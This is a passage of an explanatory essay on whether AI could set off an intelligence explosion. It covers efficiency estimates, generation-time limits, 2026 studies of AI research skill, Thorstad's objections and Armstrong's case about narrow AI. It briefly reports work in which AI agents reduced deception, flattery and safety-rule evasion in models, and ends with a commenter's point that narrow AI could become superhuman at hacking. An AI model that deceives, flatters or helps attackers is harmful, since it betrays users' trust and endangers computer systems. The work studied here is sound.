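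| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

The estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, so we can't tell from them whether an explosion would happen. They also count chips used for experiments as part of research effort. In a takeoff driven only by software, AI labour would multiply while the number of chips stayed the same. If researchers can't make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking harder, growth would be slower than these ratios imply. One attempt to measure how far labour can replace experiments was inconclusive.

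Cunningham and colleagues also use the Epoch Capabilities Index to calculate, roughly, that growth would sustain itself if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much AI reportedly helps engineers, the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, but it has been rising. The index's units are arbitrary, but this doesn't affect the comparison. If Epoch made each point half as large, the threshold would fall to about 7% and the estimate to about 4%.

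This is the best available evidence that AI progress wasn't yet speeding itself up strongly enough in September 2026. But the data are poor, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that it could soon. Ord makes the more basic point that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth heads for infinity, because that depends on the whole future course of the feedback loop.

### Why the length of a generation matters

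In the growth equation, progress is continuous, and every small gain immediately helps with the next. In reality, an AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can do any research. Ord calls this delay the generation time and shows that it changes what kinds of growth are possible.

If A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to the equation dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If instead each generation takes one unit of time and adds A² all at once, A is only 2 after the first generation, then 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million after the next four. This growth is faster than any exponential, but A is finite at every date.

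The same is true of any rule for how much each generation adds. If generations have a fixed length, only finitely many fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. So the curve can't have a vertical asymptote, a date at which it goes to infinity. It could have one only if generations got shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how AIs could accelerate progress in computer speed. Suppose AIs do all the research needed to make computers faster, and the first doubling in speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, speed grows exponentially once it reaches that limit, and computers are only 32 times as fast after four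 years and 512 times as fast after five.

Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving the way models are trained takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but he expects those improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. He finds it most plausible that progress speeds up as AIs replace people, settles into a much faster exponential, and then levels off.

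None of this means a takeoff would be safe or slow. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year without any change in the shape of the progress curve.

### From AI research to everything else

The labour model ends with a huge supply of AI researchers. To conclude that this would transform the world, someone has to show that this labour would be useful outside AI research.

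Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the case by measuring AI research effort as the number of human researchers working remotely who could make the same contribution. At 2025 rates, AI companies' computing power for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year and their efficiency in using it tenfold, so they could run 25 times as many AIs each year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If those trends continued until AI research effort matched human research effort, total research effort would then grow enormously, and Forethought expects a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

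This unit is easier to understand than a unit of intelligence, but it still has the problem of weights. The same group of AIs might match a million mathematicians but only ten people running drug trials, so the number of researchers it equals depends on the work. Forethought partly accounts for this by expecting faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in fields that need slow or expensive experiments.

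Cunningham and colleagues model AI ability as two quantities instead of one. Only narrow ability feeds back into AI research, by helping to find better algorithms, while broad ability affects the rest of the economy. Algorithmic efficiency could therefore accelerate without broad ability doing the same, for instance if AI surpassed people at improving algorithms but lacked the data to learn other kinds of work. They call this split a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration would probably extend to many tasks whose results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and might eventually spread to others.

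Ord has a similar worry about tasks without checkable answers. He thinks even unlimited computing power might not be enough for them. Several studies from 2026 make it possible to test this within AI research, because only some of that work is easy to check.

AI does very well at the part that can be checked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, all measured by public benchmarks. These included deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round the safety rules. Five agents at a time read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten problems and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

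Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help them. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' results was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that agents can produce promising methods on a scale people can't match, not as a fair contest.

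In October, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provided a fairer test of skill at choosing experiments. An AI or a human expert decided which experiments to run, and the same AI programmer carried them out for both. Each had 40 hours on one powerful chip, and the experts could revise their plans as results came in. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This matters for the labour model because choosing better experiments has the same effect as having more chips.

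How fast this skill is improving also depends on the measure. The best models' skill had been doubling every 3 months since December 2025 when measured by computing time saved. It had been doubling every 14.6 months, with no acceleration, when measured by the quality of the final result. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks to give quick, easily verified feedback.

Models do much worse when they have to judge research without trying it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. They used 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed strong opinions after discussion. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance,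 although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test can't rank the models. It also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong and who agreed with one another only 53% of the time before their discussions. A model that was better than people at spotting good research could get a low score, though that is unlikely to explain why so many models did little better than guessing.

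*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing models' proposals with what researchers went on to do. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers from 2026. The models often chose the same topics and methods as people but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI thought the AI ideas were less likely to succeed. The comparison is demanding because published papers have already been through much selection.

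There is a similar gap in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's capabilities index.

AI therefore does some parts of AI research well and others badly. This weakens the idea that skill at AI research would automatically bring good judgement elsewhere, since it hasn't yet brought good judgement about AI research. But it doesn't rule out an explosion in efficiency. It is easy to check whether a new method trains a model with less computing power, so AIs could keep finding such methods without being good at choosing between research proposals.

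### Thorstad's objections to rapid growth

Replacing intelligence with research labour doesn't answer Thorstad's objection. He grants the concept of intelligence and gives five reasons to doubt the growth that the argument assumes.

**Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.** Many things grow explosively for a while and then stop. A 1960 model had the world's population growing hyperbolically and reaching infinity in 2026, but by 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a good reason not to extend a curve indefinitely. But the restated argument makes a smaller claim than the one Thorstad attacks. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would be enough for a very large effect, even if machines didn't exceed people as people exceed mice. Efficiency by one measure has already risen 700-fold since 2019, though repeating that gain in months would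 be extraordinary.

**Good ideas become harder to find.** Drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. The research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

The labour model already allows for this through β, and the chip figures are fairly favourable to the case for an explosion. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings in that period, so each needed only about 14% more research than the one before. If every doubling of efficiency also doubled the number of AI researchers, labour would grow much faster than the difficulty, unless most of the new researchers duplicated others' work. However, ideas may run out sooner in AI software than they did in chips. Thorstad is right that the difficulty comes from the problem, not the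 researchers, so AIs would face it too.

**A single bottleneck limits how much AI can speed up a whole process.** If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect something similar to cause "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of model training that it is good at and is then held back by the rest.

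This is Thorstad's best objection to a takeoff within hours or days. It is much weaker against a takeoff over a year or two, because a tenfold acceleration would still be enormous. AI may also ease the bottleneck. If experiments are the slow part, an AI that chooses them better needs fewer of them, and the *TasteVal* results suggest that AI can already do this on some problems.

**Physical resources run out.** The smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and chips overheat if they use too much power. These are limits on hardware, which the labour model holds fixed. The model is about how much more work the same chips could do, so the relevant limit is how efficient software can become, which nobody knows. Thorstad suggests that researchers may have already found most of the improvements, since they have worked on search algorithms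 and neural networks for a long time, but recent gains make this hard to believe for neural networks.

**Performance grows more slowly than computing power.** Exponentially more computing has often produced only steady gains at tasks such as predicting the weather. This affects what an explosion in research labour would achieve, but not whether one could happen, because the labour model doesn't cover performance. If a thousand times as many AI researchers produced only slightly better forecasts or medicines, an explosion could happen without changing much outside the computer industry.

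So defenders of the labour model have good answers to the objection about ideas and to most of the objection about physical limits. They have no general answer to bottlenecks, or to the possibility that much more research labour would bring only modest gains in other fields.

### A narrow system can still be dangerous

Even if the sceptics are right that an explosion in AI research would leave many other abilities behind, the result could still be dangerous, as AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong explains in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He thinks general intelligence is possible and deserves the most worry, but that it may be much harder to build than people assume.

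Armstrong imagines that there are three kinds of intelligence (social, spatial and scientific), each on a scale from 0 to 100. A system's power is the three scores multiplied together, so a very low score in one area is a serious handicap. He then supposes that the first three systems below would take equal effort to build, and that merging specialists works badly:

| System | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
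|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Good at two things | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Social specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Social and spatial specialists merged | 21 | 21 | 5 | 2,205 |

Multiplying the scores favours balance, but the social specialist still ranks first because its one great strength was so easy to build. Armstrong concludes that the most dangerous AI might have the bare minimum of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one area. The numbers are invented, and different ones would give a different winner, so the example shows only that danger doesn't have to increase with generality.

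A commenter under the post objects that a narrow system has only one way to reach its goal and fails if that way doesn't work, while a general system can search for others. Another commenter points out that a person using a narrow tool supplies whatever general intelligence it lacks. For example, an AI could become superhuman at breaking into computers by training on results that a computer can check, since an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked. A person with bad intentions could then choose the targets.
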